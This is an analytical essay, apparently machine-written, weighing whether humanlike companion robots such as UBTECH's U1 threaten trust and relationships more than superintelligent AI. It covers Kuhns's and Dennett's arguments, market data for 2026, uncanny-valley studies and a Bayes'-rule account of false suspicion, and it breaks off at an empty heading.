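# Whether humanlike robots could be a greater risk than superintelligent AI

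## Who says humanlike robots could be the greater risk, and what is the claim?

Some warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) concern machines that look, speak and behave so much like people that nobody can tell them apart, and that damage social life as a result. Others concern engineers losing control of an AI system far cleverer than any person. William Kuhns (2024) suggested in *Blade Runner*, an essay in the media-studies journal *New Explorations*, that the humanlike machines may be the worse problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2023) had made a stronger claim in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, though he was thinking more of software than of robots.

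The word "robot" covers very different machines, so it matters which kind a writer means. A humanoid robot has a head, a trunk, arms and usually legs. A warehouse machine with a blank visor for a face is humanoid, though nobody would mistake it for a person. A humanlike robot is a humanoid robot that is also made to have the face, skin, voice and manner of a person. One example is Sophia, the talking robot from Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong with which Kuhns opens his essay, although its bare metal skullcap immediately shows that it is a machine. An indistinguishable robot is a humanlike robot that people who meet it cannot tell from a human, and there is no known example of one.

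Superintelligent AI means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, with or without a body. The philosopher David Chalmers imagined systems that would be to people what people are to a mouse, in a public debate with Dennett that John Brockman published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019). People who fear such systems worry most about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A collapse of civilisation from which people recovered after some centuries would not count.

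Robots can do harm because they look like people, because they do people's work, or because of how many there are. On looks, Dennett disliked the thought, in the same debate, of millions of old people settling for an artificial companion that is a fake in most of the ways that matter. A plain machine that brushed their teeth would raise no such worry. On work, if a robot pushes a wheelchair as well as a paid carer does, it threatens the carer's wage even if it looks nothing like a person.

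Number means that a robot's makers can copy it at will. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) described asking his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. He thought such a robot would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise, because a prison cell would barely inconvenience it and dismantling it would not kill it as long as somebody kept its software. Of these properties, only a human appearance is unique to humanlike robots. A superintelligent system with no face could also do people's work and run as a million copies.

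### Kuhns's essay

Kuhns is an independent researcher who has spent much of his career on Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist who held that people's tools reshape the people. That background explains why the essay has more to say about Greta Garbo than about motors and batteries. Most of it is a forecast. Kuhns lists seven "drivers" that he thinks push robots towards human form:

- Robots will take over jobs that people find dirty, dangerous, distant or dull, and he thinks a human body suits such a variety of tasks.
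- People see human traits in everything, from their gods to Winnie the Pooh.
- Buyers of robot carers, nannies and sexual partners will want them to resemble the people whose company they would choose.
- Words carry only 7 per cent of what passes between two people in conversation, so a chatbot needs a voice and a body to supply the rest.
- The Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who compares typed conversations cannot tell it from a human, has taught AI developers to value imitation.
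- Bioengineers are learning to grow the materials. In 2022 a team in Tokyo reported that it had covered a robot finger in living human skin.
- A century of photography and film has accustomed people to look for exalted versions of themselves in images made by machines, and robots would satisfy that craving in the flesh, or something like it.

The items on this list vary in strength. The argument from jobs supports only a human body plan, since a robot doesn't need skin or a smile to clean a nuclear plant. Living skin gives engineers a way to make robots more humanlike but doesn't explain why they would want to. The 7 per cent figure comes from a 1971 book by the psychologist Albert Mehrabian on how people communicate emotions and attitudes. Kuhns extends it to any goal-oriented exchange, which would imply that a letter conveys almost nothing. Companionship is the strongest driver, because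 the customer is paying for the resemblance itself.

Kuhns phrases the harms as four questions. People may let their robot copies replace them instead of working with the copies as partners, as in Walter Tevis's novel *Mockingbird*, where robots preside over the drugged and illiterate humans who remain. Machines that replicate human bodies and personalities may also acquire human greed and appetite for manipulation and power. People who live among lookalikes may grow confused about what is real, and Kuhns quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier: "We can confuse ourselves into extinction." Finally, synthetic people may devalue real ones, much as bad coins drive out good ones under Gresham's law, though it would take evidence about how people treat one another to tell whether this happens.

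The harms on his list seem to have different causes. Replacement depends mainly on the work robots can do, while confusion comes from their looking human. Devaluation requires robots that both look human and are numerous, since a single one would not be enough to cause it. The copied vices depend on none of these properties, because a system without a face can learn manipulation from human writing just as easily.

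Kuhns spends very little of the essay comparing humanlike robots with superintelligence. In the abstract he writes that robot doppelgangers "may prove more problematic" for humans than AI superintelligence. On the last page he only asks whether they will prove "perhaps more threatening", then hopes that living beside them might help people to discover their humanity anew. He doesn't argue for the ranking anywhere in between, and he doesn't estimate the probability or size of either danger. He lists chores that people could hand over to robots but doesn't discuss the wages of those who do them now, and he doesn't mention elections.

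A deeper difficulty is that Kuhns's robots are themselves superintelligent. He writes of mingling daily with "superintelligent robots designed to resemble us", and presents the human form as an answer to superintelligence. He takes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari the idea that AI is an alien kind of mind, and expects people to domesticate it, as they once domesticated animals, by giving it a body and senses like their own. His humanlike robots are therefore a form of superintelligent AI, so the two can't be compared as separate risks. If robots came to rule as they do in *Mockingbird*, it would be mainly because of their abilities and the power people had given them, and very little because of their appearance. A fair test of his suggestion has to ask what harm robots of roughly human ability would do if nobody ever built anything more intelligent.

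Kuhns prints, but does not answer, an objection to the forecast itself. Andrey Mir, another writer on media, read an early version and replied by email that full replicas of humans will never be possible, because humans have a freedom that robots could likely never match. He added that a networked entity is more feasible than a human replica, and that the closer AI comes to "awakening", the less it will need to copy humans, which would make the humanlike robot a passing stage.

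The point about freedom is the weaker one. A robot could deceive everyone it met without having any freedom of the relevant sort, since people would have only its behaviour to go on. Mir's point about need is harder to answer, and Dennett held a similar view. In Big Think's *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?* he called it a "very dubious assumption" that AI becomes more intelligent by becoming more human. According to the accompanying text, however, human touches make AI more marketable. Mir considers what an advancing AI would need, but companies build what customers will pay for. In the 2019 debate Dennett himself expected elder care to become the major market for AI, with good commercial reasons to make the machines seem human. Mir's argument therefore counts against humanlike robots as workers or as a route to higher intelligence, but hardly against humanlike companions.

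### Dennett's counterfeit people

Dennett, who taught at Tufts University and died in April 2024, ranked the dangers with far less hesitation. In his 2023 *Atlantic* article, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and said they could destroy economies and human freedom. He wanted the law to ban both making them and passing them along.

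Dennett compared counterfeit people to counterfeit money. Societies have treated counterfeiting money as a very serious crime, sometimes punishable by death, because false money undermines the trust on which they depend. AI now allows anybody to counterfeit a person, and Dennett expected this to damage trust enormously, even if people learn to expose the fakes for a while. He also argued that whoever controls people's attention can use these counterfeits to frighten and distract them, and to talk them into policies that leave them open to more manipulation, until they acquiesce in their own subjugation or stop paying attention altogether. Democracy, in his view, depends on the informed consent of the governed and would not survive this. He added that these weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

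These claims mainly concern software. Dennett's counterfeits pass for real in "digital environments", and the example he gave a year later, in The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), was a video call in which the Dennett on his interviewer's screen might be a deepfake. The interview also contains his most direct comparison of the two risks. He said "Yawn!" to the prospect of a conscious AI that takes over the world and enslaves people, but warned that the loss of human trust, if nobody established new rules, "could be the end of civilisation". Others have since extended the worry to chatbots that nobody mistakes for humans. In UnHerd's *AI and the false consciousness trap* (2026), the economist Yanis Varoufakis warns that people who ascribe human traits to these programs hand power to the companies behind them.

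Dennett's reason does not support his superlative claim. We can judge from a thing's ability to reproduce how far its harm can spread and how hard it will be to recall, but not how severe the harm is. The common cold, for example, reproduces and a bomb does not, yet the bomb does far worse harm to the people it hits. The argument from reproduction is also weaker for robots than for software, because a program can copy itself at almost no cost, while every robot body needs materials and a factory.

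The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, took the danger seriously but doubted the analogy with money. He argued that forgery chiefly hurt the sovereign, who needed control of the coinage to tax and pay. In many periods counterfeit money helped trade when gold and silver were scarce, and the death penalty for forgery disappeared as power passed from monarchs to parliaments. A critic on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions objected that Dennett shifts from a loss of trust, in the case of money, to a loss of freedom, in the case of people, and later to the loss of civilisation as a whole. Each loss is bigger than the last and would need its own argument. Kuhns's use of Gresham's law relies on the same comparison with coins, so it faces some of the same objections.

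Schliesser's other reply is more relevant to robots. He wrote that digital environments are important but are not the whole of civilisation, because politicians still have to vote in person and couples still have to attend their weddings. Even if counterfeit people had already polluted the online world, he argued, there would be time to keep them out of the physical one. A reader who commented on his essay gave the example of a counterfeit person who arranges a date online and then fails to appear. A robot indistinguishable from a human would appear, so the physical world would no longer offer the protection Schliesser relies on. This is probably the best reason for thinking that a body would add to the danger Dennett described.

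### Two readings of "greater risk"

Someone who calls humanlike robots the greater risk may mean that they are more pressing, because they will do harm sooner or more surely than superintelligent AI and so deserve attention first. Or the person may mean that robots have the larger expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A harm of size 1 with a 90 per cent chance of happening has an expected loss of 0.9, while a harm of size 1,000 with a 1 per cent chance has an expected loss of 10. Most people would call the first harm more pressing, even though its expected loss is smaller.

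Dennett made both kinds of claim at different times. In *The Singularity* (2015), he compared the AI takeover to an urban legend and complained that it distracted people from "a more pressing problem". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, as quoted in Maden's *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (2024), he preferred to worry about scenarios that were "less dramatic, but much more likely". Both passages are about people handing decisions to machines that do not understand what they are doing, not about lookalikes. By calling his scenarios "less dramatic", he also conceded that a takeover would be the larger harm, a concession he did not make when he later wrote of "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". The support for his earlier position therefore cannot simply be carried over to the later one.

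Schliesser thought extinction by AI was much more far-fetched than the danger from counterfeit people, but also scarier, because extinction is worse than the fall of a civilisation. Those two judgements alone don't establish which expected loss is larger.

Kuhns's wording fits either reading, but his timetable gives little support to the claim that robots are more pressing. He describes superintelligence as "soon-to-arrive" and expects robots almost indistinguishable from people to become commonplace within the lifetime of today's young children, so his timetable does not have the robots arriving first. Dennett could assume that the danger he described would come first. In the 2019 debate he feared what would happen "long before" superintelligence, and Chalmers, on the other side, did not expect superintelligence within fifty years. Both spoke before the present generation of AI systems existed.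 Today's counterfeit people are voices and faces on a screen, and their arrival does not show that a robot able to pass for a person across a table is close behind. The case that robots are the more pressing risk now depends on how soon anyone can build such robots in quantity.

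## How close are mass-produced robots that could pass for people?

The UWORLD U1, a companion robot with silicone skin, is the closest thing to a robot that could pass for a person on the market at the end of 2026. Its maker, UBTECH, is a Shenzhen company that builds its other full-size humanoids mainly for industry. The U1 imitates some parts of a person rather well and others hardly at all. UBTECH has cut its delivery plans for the year by at least four-fifths.

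### UBTECH's U1

On 30 June 2026, UBTECH launched the U1 series, which it called the first full-size "ultra-bionic" humanoids designed for mass production (UBTECH, 2026). They are life-size robots with realistic faces and skin. The cheapest version costs 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) but is only half a body. The full-length U1 Pro costs 169,800 yuan. The top model, the Ultra, costs 880,000 yuan for the female version and 990,000 for the male version, according to HK01's *全球首款全尺寸超仿生機械人售價¥17萬 主打情感陪伴模樣可定製*, a report from a technology fair in Wuzhen in November.

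UBTECH is selling the U1 as a companion rather than for housework. It claims that the robot's language model recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90 per cent accuracy, but the announcement describes no test behind that figure. The company also plans to donate 100 customised U1s in 2026 that recreate "designated individuals", with a 3D reconstruction of the person's face and a copy of their voice. Cheng (2026), in *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*, lists recipients including old people whose children have left home, parents who have lost an only child, and the families of people officially recognised as martyrs. Some of these robots would presumably be copies of people who have died. They would be counterfeits of particular people in something like Dennett's sense, although the families would know they were robots. Paying customers can also order a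 likeness for an extra fee, with the permission of the person it portrays.

UBTECH reported 13,361 orders by the day of the launch, and its founder, Zhou Jian, hoped to deliver more than 10,000 robots within the year. The company sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in all of 2025, according to *优必选CEO周剑：超仿生人形机器人订单破万* (王, 2026). By September, Zhou expected to deliver only 1,500 to 2,000 U1s in 2026, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The first customers included two Chinese car dealership groups and a robot park in South Korea. On 28 September, the company's shop on the retail site JD told a reporter that it had not delivered any U1s, but head office told the reporter's newspaper that deliveries had begun (杨, 2026, *独家|仿生机器人交付延期？*).

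UBTECH blames the shortfall on production limits, according to Geekweek's *Przełomowy humanoid miał podbić świat. Ruszyły dostawy i jest zaskoczenie* (2026), which relays a report by the Chinese outlet TMTPost. The economist Pan Helin told The Standard's sister paper that poor-quality orders and weak demand were more likely causes. Geekweek adds that customers could reserve a robot with a refundable deposit of a few thousand yuan, and that UBTECH has not disclosed how many went on to pay in full. A refundable deposit shows curiosity more than a willingness to spend 170,000 yuan. UBTECH opened a factory in September with a planned capacity of over 10,000 humanoids a year, so production limits will be a much less convincing explanation if deliveries of the U1 stay low through 2027.

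The Standard reports that most versions of the machine cannot walk by themselves or do chores, and that even the top model runs for only two to four hours on a charge. UBTECH replied that this is typical of full-size humanoids, according to TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology. That may well be true, but a robot that has to recharge partway through a dinner is not going to pass for a person.

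### Moya and IRON

Other companies have concentrated on different parts of the body. Early in 2026, the Shanghai start-up DroidUp showed Moya, a robot that walks on its own legs and has skin warmed to between 32 and 36 degrees Celsius. DroidUp claims that Moya's walk is 92 per cent accurate. TechRadar's *The world's first 'biomimetic AI robot' just strolled in* (2026) said it was unclear how anyone had measured this, and called the figure generous for a robot that shuffled so gingerly. It also said the plasticky skin, dead eyes and jerky movements made Moya easy to recognise as a robot. DroidUp planned to put Moya on sale in late 2026 for 1.2 million yuan, or about $173,000, but deliveries may fall well behind that plan, as they did with the U1.

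The carmaker XPeng has built a robot called IRON that walks so fluently that many viewers suspected it was a person in a robot costume. In November 2025, XPeng's staff cut open its outer covering on stage to show that nobody was inside. The walk had passed for human, although nobody had mistaken the whole machine for an ordinary person. IRON fell on its face at a public demonstration in a Shenzhen shopping centre on 31 January 2026. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸人形機器人加速商業落地 整機出口將翻倍增長*, XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in November 2026 that the first production models would start trials in some of the company's own shops early in 2027, and that XPeng would launch IRON for outside business customers in the second quarter.

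### Which parts could pass?

A face that hardly moves is fairly easy to imitate. Visitors to the Wuzhen fair stopped to shake hands with a U1 Pro, and one told reporters that its skin and expressions were just like a real person's. But these visitors had come to look at robots, so their praise doesn't show that a U1 would fool somebody who wasn't expecting one. UBTECH claims more than 300 combined "micro-expressions", but The Standard describes the expressions of lifelike companion robots as stiff. A U1 sitting in a hotel lobby might pass for a person at a glance from several metres away, but it would probably fail once somebody sat down opposite and began to talk.

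The skin looks convincing. It has pores and visible blood vessels, and workers implant the eyelashes and eyebrows by hand, one hair at a time, according to Kenh14's *Bán hơn mười ba nghìn chiếc với giá đắt đỏ*. Making a robot feel human to the touch is harder. DroidUp warms Moya's skin for this reason, and UBTECH has given the U1 a layer of sensors so that it can respond to a hug. But the male U1 is 183 centimetres tall and weighs 42 kilograms, and anybody who leaned on it would notice that it weighs little more than half as much as a typical man of that height.

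A robot's voice is the feature that could pass for human the longest. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that listeners who heard recordings of real and cloned voices correctly identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A robot must also match its lips to its words. UBTECH claims to keep the delay under 20 milliseconds, which few people would notice, if true.

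The best robots' walk could briefly pass for a person's on a flat floor. IRON has walked that convincingly, but it has also fallen, and a fall can end the impression abruptly. Most U1s can't attempt a humanlike walk.

Hands are further behind. The U1 Pro can raise a hand and shake hands, but Kenh14 reports that it cannot cook, sweep or tidy a room. The research firm IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) expected dexterous hands to develop rapidly and described them as critical for fine manipulation, which ordinary life requires. People would recognize a robot within seconds if it had to find its keys or take off a coat.

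How well a machine passes for human in conversation depends on the setting. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges exchange typed messages for five minutes with a person and a program. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Typing hides pauses that would be awkward from a robot with a face. UBTECH advertises a first reaction within half a second, but buyers complain about slow replies.

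A robot is only as convincing as its least humanlike visible part, and no robot on sale yet combines the best available version of every part. A robot receptionist behind a desk wouldn't need to walk and could get by with clumsy hands, so it may be able to deceive people briefly years before a robot could do so at a party. Schliesser's argument that the physical world still offers protection is therefore likely to weaken first where people sit still and exchange a few routine sentences.

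### The uncanny valley

Customers may also be uneasy around robots that look almost human. In his 1970 essay *The Uncanny Valley*, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to robots as they become more humanlike, until the likeness is close but still imperfect. Warmth then turns suddenly into unease, and it returns only when the likeness is nearly complete. The valley is this dip on a graph of warmth against likeness. Mori's example was an artificial hand that looks real but feels cold and limp when somebody shakes it. He thought that movement would deepen the valley, and he advised designers to stop short of it. He offered the curve as a conjecture, without measurements.

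Researchers have since tested the uncanny valley many times. *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) pooled 72 studies and found a large effect, of about one standard deviation. Many of those experiments used distorted, blended or computer-generated faces, which is quite different from spending time with a robot. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* (Mara, Appel and Gnambs, 2022) covered only robots, in 49 studies with 3,556 participants. People liked robots more as they went from slightly to moderately humanlike. The studies included too few highly humanlike robots to show whether people liked those less.

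There is good evidence that people dislike faces that look slightly wrong, but very little about how they respond to a robot like the U1 after living with it for months. Public reactions are mixed. One person who watched a video of Moya said they would throw it off the balcony if it took two steps towards the bed, while a visitor at Wuzhen said they would consider buying a U1 in old age. The uncanny valley may make humanlike robots harder to sell for some years, but it offers no lasting protection against deception. On Mori's curve, the unease disappears once the imitation is good enough, which is when the risk of mistaking a robot for a person becomes serious.

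### How many robots are there, and what do they cost?

The analyst firm Counterpoint Research estimates in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) that customers installed about 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to the firm's figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). In August, Counterpoint expected the year's total to exceed 50,000.

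Other firms give different counts for 2025. Omdia estimated about 13,000 humanoids and IDC over 18,000, while Frost & Sullivan counted 35,000, according to HK01's *沙利文2026全球人形機械人報告* (2026). Frost & Sullivan credits UBTECH alone with 13,838, but the company sold only 1,079 full-size humanoids that year, so that count must include many small machines. Worldwide, Frost & Sullivan counted only 5,300 full-size humanoids that run on their own AI rather than by remote control or a fixed script. All the firms agree the market is growing very fast from a small base.

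Very few of these robots are humanlike. If UBTECH delivers 1,500 to 2,000 U1s in 2026 and Counterpoint's forecast for the year is right, U1s will make up 3 or 4 per cent of all humanoids shipped. The true share could be somewhat higher. Counterpoint gives UBTECH 19.8 per cent of third-quarter shipments, or roughly 3,200 robots, and says that its lifelike models helped. That is hard to reconcile with Zhou's estimate, since U1 deliveries began only in mid-September. But even if all 3,200 had been U1s, they would have been about 8 per cent of the nine-month total. The typical humanoid of 2026 looks plainly mechanical and performs at shows or helps researchers collect data. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) attributes over 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of the year to those uses, 13 per cent to manufacturing, and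 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics. Homes took less than 1 per cent in 2025, according to IDC.

The average price of a humanoid robot fell from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 a year later, according to IDC figures cited in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). A basic model from the Chinese company Noetix sells for less than $1,600. The average can fall because makers sell more small robots, even if full-size ones cost as much to build as before. UBTECH's industrial Walker robots cost about 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) each, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese robot maker UBTech expands into consumer market with new brand* (2026), and the company made a net loss of 339 million yuan in the first half of 2026. Cheap, plain robots could still put pressure on wages, but realistic faces are harder to make cheaply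 while workers have to implant the eyebrows by hand.

### Forecasts

In April 2026 the market research firm IDC expected annual shipments of humanoids to pass 510,000 by 2030, and by September it had raised this to more than 750,000, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). Smart Analytics Global, another research firm, expects half a million. During 2026 the investment bank Morgan Stanley tripled its forecast for China that year to 50,000. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports that in January the bank RBC Capital Markets put the potential world market at $9 trillion by 2050. Research firms sell reports to the companies they cover and banks do business with investors, so both gain from interest in a growing industry.

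Robot makers have the most direct interest in high forecasts, but their forecasts aren't always wrong. In February the founder of Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, was aiming to ship 10,000 to 20,000 humanoids in 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree founder expects up to 20,000 humanoid robot shipments this year* (2026). Counterpoint's figures imply that Unitree had shipped about 11,000 by the end of September. UBTECH's projections for lifelike robots deserve much less trust. At the launch of the U1, an executive cited estimates that the Chinese market for "ultra-bionic" humanoids could grow from tens of billions of yuan in 2026 to around a trillion by 2036. Even the 2026 figure looks several times too high, because IDC put worldwide revenue from humanoids of every kind at about $740 million (roughly 5 billion yuan) in the first half of that year.

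During 2026, forecasters underestimated the number of humanoid robots, while UBTECH greatly overestimated how many humanlike ones it would deliver. If the humanlike share stayed at the U1's 3 or 4 per cent, IDC's forecast for 2030 would mean some 20,000 to 30,000 new humanlike robots worldwide that year. That would be enough to make them familiar in showrooms and some care homes, but nearly everyone would still meet far more counterfeit people on screens than in person. The share could rise quickly if engineers combined IRON's walk and a good pair of hands with a face like the U1's, at the price of a family car, but none of these forecasts gives a date for that.

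## What would humanlike robots do to trust and to human relationships?

Trust suffers when people are wrong, or fear they are wrong, about whether they are dealing with a person. Forecasts for 2030 imply a few tens of thousands of new humanlike robots a year, far too few to make people doubt that the strangers they pass in the street are human. That doubt could begin sooner in a hotel lobby or a care home, where someone might meet such a robot every day. Relationships can suffer even when nobody is mistaken, because people also grow attached to machines they know are machines.

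### Three kinds of mistaken identity

People who meet a humanlike robot may take it for a human, for one particular human, or for another robot of the same model.

Mistaking a robot for a human does harm when someone relies on something true only of humans. A human stranger who borrows a car and promises to return it risks their reputation and freedom by breaking the promise. The invulnerable robot that Dennett described to his students has very little to lose, so a lender who thinks it is human will trust its promise too much. Many encounters involve no such reliance. For example, a tourist who mistakes a robot for a human is not harmed by the mistake if the robot gives correct directions to the station.

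A robot can also mislead people who know it is a machine. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes a scale for designs that suggest human qualities a machine doesn't have. At level 0, a machine such as a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't present itself as humanlike. At level 1, it has some human features but keeps reminding people that it is a machine. At level 2, it calls itself "I" and lets people think it has its own aims, and at level 3, it claims to have feelings and a lasting self. A companion robot that told its owner it had missed her would be at level 3, even if she knew it was a machine. The scale is a preliminary draft meant to make designers think, and it doesn't measure how much unearned trust each level produces.

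Telling people that they are talking to a machine may not help much. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that people may know this and still respond as though the system had a human mind. They attribute this to fluent language, so a loudspeaker could have the same effect, though a human face might strengthen it.

People may also mistake a robot for a particular person, and UBTECH already sells copies of individuals. One robot would be enough for some frauds, such as collecting a child from school. At present, though, a criminal with a cloned voice can phone thousands of people from another country for less than the price of one robot. The robot would also have to travel to its victim, fool somebody who knows the real person well for several minutes, and leave without falling. If it failed, the police could examine it. Robots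 could become more useful to criminals if banks and families respond to deepfakes by insisting on meeting in person, because a physical double could pass that check.

The third mistake, in which one robot passes for another, happens only with mass-produced things. Arnold and Scheutz, in *HRI ethics and type-token ambiguity*, describe it using the philosophical distinction between a type, such as the word "the", and its tokens, the individual occurrences of that word on a page. A household robot is a token of its model, but after a few years it is also a particular machine that has learned how its owner likes to be helped out of the bath. A familiar human face is very good evidence of a familiar character because almost nobody shares one, but a mass-produced face identifies only the model. If a burglar sends an identical robot to the owner's door, she might let it in because she has trusted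 that face for years.

Some of her trust ought to carry over to other robots of the same model. If her robot has lifted her safely five hundred times, she has good reason to expect that another running the same software will too. Drivers trust the brakes of a hired car on the same grounds. Her trust shouldn't carry over where it depends on who controls the robot, what information it holds about her and who receives its reports. Even a single robot can change in these respects, because its maker can replace the software overnight without changing its face. Arnold and Scheutz point out that a robot could also quickly pass what it has learned about a person to many other robots, so confiding in one may in effect mean confiding in all of them.

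Robots could prove their identity in other ways. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "addressability" for having a stable identity that others can find and hold to account. Humans have it through their bodies, names and identity papers. An AI agent could get it from a public register or a cryptographic key. The owner's phone could check a robot's key before unlocking the door, which would stop the burglar's robot if the owner used the check every time. But people recognise faces without effort, and they are likely to tire of a security check soon.

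Of the three mistakes, only the last requires large numbers of robots. Two delivery machines with blank visors are just as easy to mistake for each other, so this mistake hardly depends on a human appearance. A human face adds to the danger mainly by encouraging people to confide in the machine.

### The cost of false suspicion

People who know that humanlike robots are about may begin to suspect one another. Suppose that one passer-by in 1,000 is a robot, and that observers judge correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether they are looking at a robot or a human. Among 100,000 passers-by, the judgements would come out like this:

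| | Judged to be a robot | Judged to be human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Humans | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Observers would pick out 5,090 supposed robots, of whom 4,995, or about 98 per cent, would be human. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence has come in, produces the same answer. The probability that somebody judged to be a robot really is one equals

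(0.001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019,

or slightly under 2 per cent. The observers are good at their task, but humans are so much more common that a 5 per cent error rate among them swamps the few robots. For half of the suspicions to be correct, either one passer-by in 20 would have to be a robot or observers would have to be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

One robot per 1,000 people is itself a high figure. Worldwide, it would mean about eight million humanlike robots, which would take manufacturers more than 250 years to make at 30,000 a year. At one robot per 300,000 people, which is closer to what the forecasts for 2030 imply, only about one in 16,000 of those judged to be robots would actually be one.

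Asking a second and third observer would help if their judgments were independent. With the original figures, there would be about an 87 per cent chance that somebody whom three observers independently judged to be a robot was one. Real observers would tend to make the same errors, though, because they would all look for the same signs. If a man's face moves very little because he has Parkinson's disease, he would look suspicious to all three observers for the same reason. False suspicion would therefore fall repeatedly on the same people, many of whom already have trouble with how strangers treat them.

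The table is also partly reassuring. Of the 94,910 passers-by judged to be human, only five are robots, so an observer who sees nothing odd about a stranger is wrong about once in 19,000 times. It would still be reasonable to trust strangers in ordinary situations, and to ignore most suspicions unless a mistake would be very serious. Someone who knew that a suspicion had a 2 per cent chance of being right could still chat to the stranger at a bus stop, but would have good reason to ask for identification before handing over the keys to a safe.

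All this assumes that observers can usually detect robots. If robots became indistinguishable from people, observers could only guess, and the probability that a given stranger was a robot would stay at one in 1,000 whatever they thought. People with stiff faces would then have less to fear from careful observers, but nobody could show by their appearance that they were human. Whether people went on trusting strangers would depend on how common they believed robots to be, so an exaggerated news report could do a lot of damage.

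### Gresham's law

Kuhns fears that synthetic people will devalue real ones, and he bases this fear on Gresham's law. As he describes it, when gold or silver coins circulate alongside identical-looking coins of baser metal, they all eventually fall to the value of the fakes. He fears that robots would similarly debase the human soul and humanity's inheritance of art, poetry and thought.

Gresham's law doesn't quite describe Kuhns's process. It applies when the law requires people to accept two coins at the same face value, although one contains more precious metal. People who can tell the coins apart spend the bad ones and hold on to the good ones, which go out of circulation but keep their full value. But Kuhns's process requires that nobody can tell the coins apart. It is more like a used-car market in which buyers can't spot the bad cars. They offer only what an average car is worth, so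 the owners of good cars are offered less than their cars are worth.

The comparison with used cars fits some dealings between strangers. People value a letter of condolence or a smile across a bar partly because it shows that somebody made an effort or felt something. If robots could produce these with almost no effort, and nobody could tell which came from robots, all of them would be weaker evidence of goodwill, including those from humans.

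The comparison with coins, which are interchangeable, doesn't fit people who know each other. A father doesn't value his daughter at the average worth of everything that looks like a daughter, and no law obliges him to accept a robot's affection as equal to hers. The comparison is even weaker for art, because Shakespeare's plays would be just as good in a city full of robots.

Gresham's law in its proper sense suggests a different outcome. People would save human company for those they valued most and use robots for everyone else. A bank might put robots at its counters and reserve human staff for its richest customers. Human attention would become scarcer in public and more prized, which would hurt mainly people who have little company in private. This could happen without anybody mistaking a robot for a human, so the robots wouldn't need to look like people.

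### Identical faces

Thousands of robots made from one mould would also fill streets and shops with the same face. *The clone devaluation effect* (Yonemitsu, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) examines how people might react to this. The paper opens with the mistaken claim that engineers have already built robots indistinguishable from humans, but its experiments don't depend on that claim because they used photographs of people.

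In the first study, 112 people in Japan rated the eeriness of edited pictures on a seven-point scale. The pictures showed six men with the same face, six men with different faces, or one man alone. Participants found the identical faces eerier than the different ones, with a medium effect size of 0.59, and also less pleasant and less realistic. The researchers had edited the pictures of different faces in the same way, so clumsy editing is unlikely to explain the result.

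In a second study, with 175 people, two matching faces were enough to seem eerie. Eeriness rose with the number of matching faces up to four, and five were no eerier than four. Dogs with identical faces did not seem eerier than dogs with different ones, perhaps because most people can't tell one husky from another.

The researchers think people are disturbed more by the apparent duplication of a person than by the repetition of facial features. They pasted one famous twin's face onto the other twin's body, and did the same with pairs of unrelated celebrities. The 99 participants who recognised everybody found the twins much less eerie than the unrelated pairs. In a larger study with 881 people, the researchers told one group that the lookalikes were twins, triplets and so on, but this innocent explanation reduced the eeriness only slightly. In a follow-up paper, Yonemitsu and colleagues rearranged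 the features within each face so that nobody could recognise it. Identical scrambled faces were hardly eerier than different ones. That experiment had only 22 participants, and the researchers call its support for their explanation indirect.

They also suggest that identical faces are eerie because they seem improbable, but their results on this are less clear. Participants rated cartoons in which all the characters looked alike as less realistic than photographs, but also as far less eerie. So a lack of realism can't be enough to make an image eerie, although it may matter in a picture that people expect to be realistic.

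The experiments offer little support for Kuhns's fear, because they measured how people reacted to duplicates and didn't test whether seeing them made people think less of ordinary humans afterwards. The experiments also lasted only minutes. People who passed six identical shop assistants every morning might stop noticing them, as they stop noticing identical cars.

If customers find identical robots eerie, manufacturers have a reason to vary the faces. Varied faces would make it easier to mistake a robot for a human, because people could no longer spot robots by noticing the same face on two strangers in a room. But they would also make it harder to mistake one robot for another, so a burglar who wanted to pass off one robot as another would need one with the right face.

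### Regard for other people

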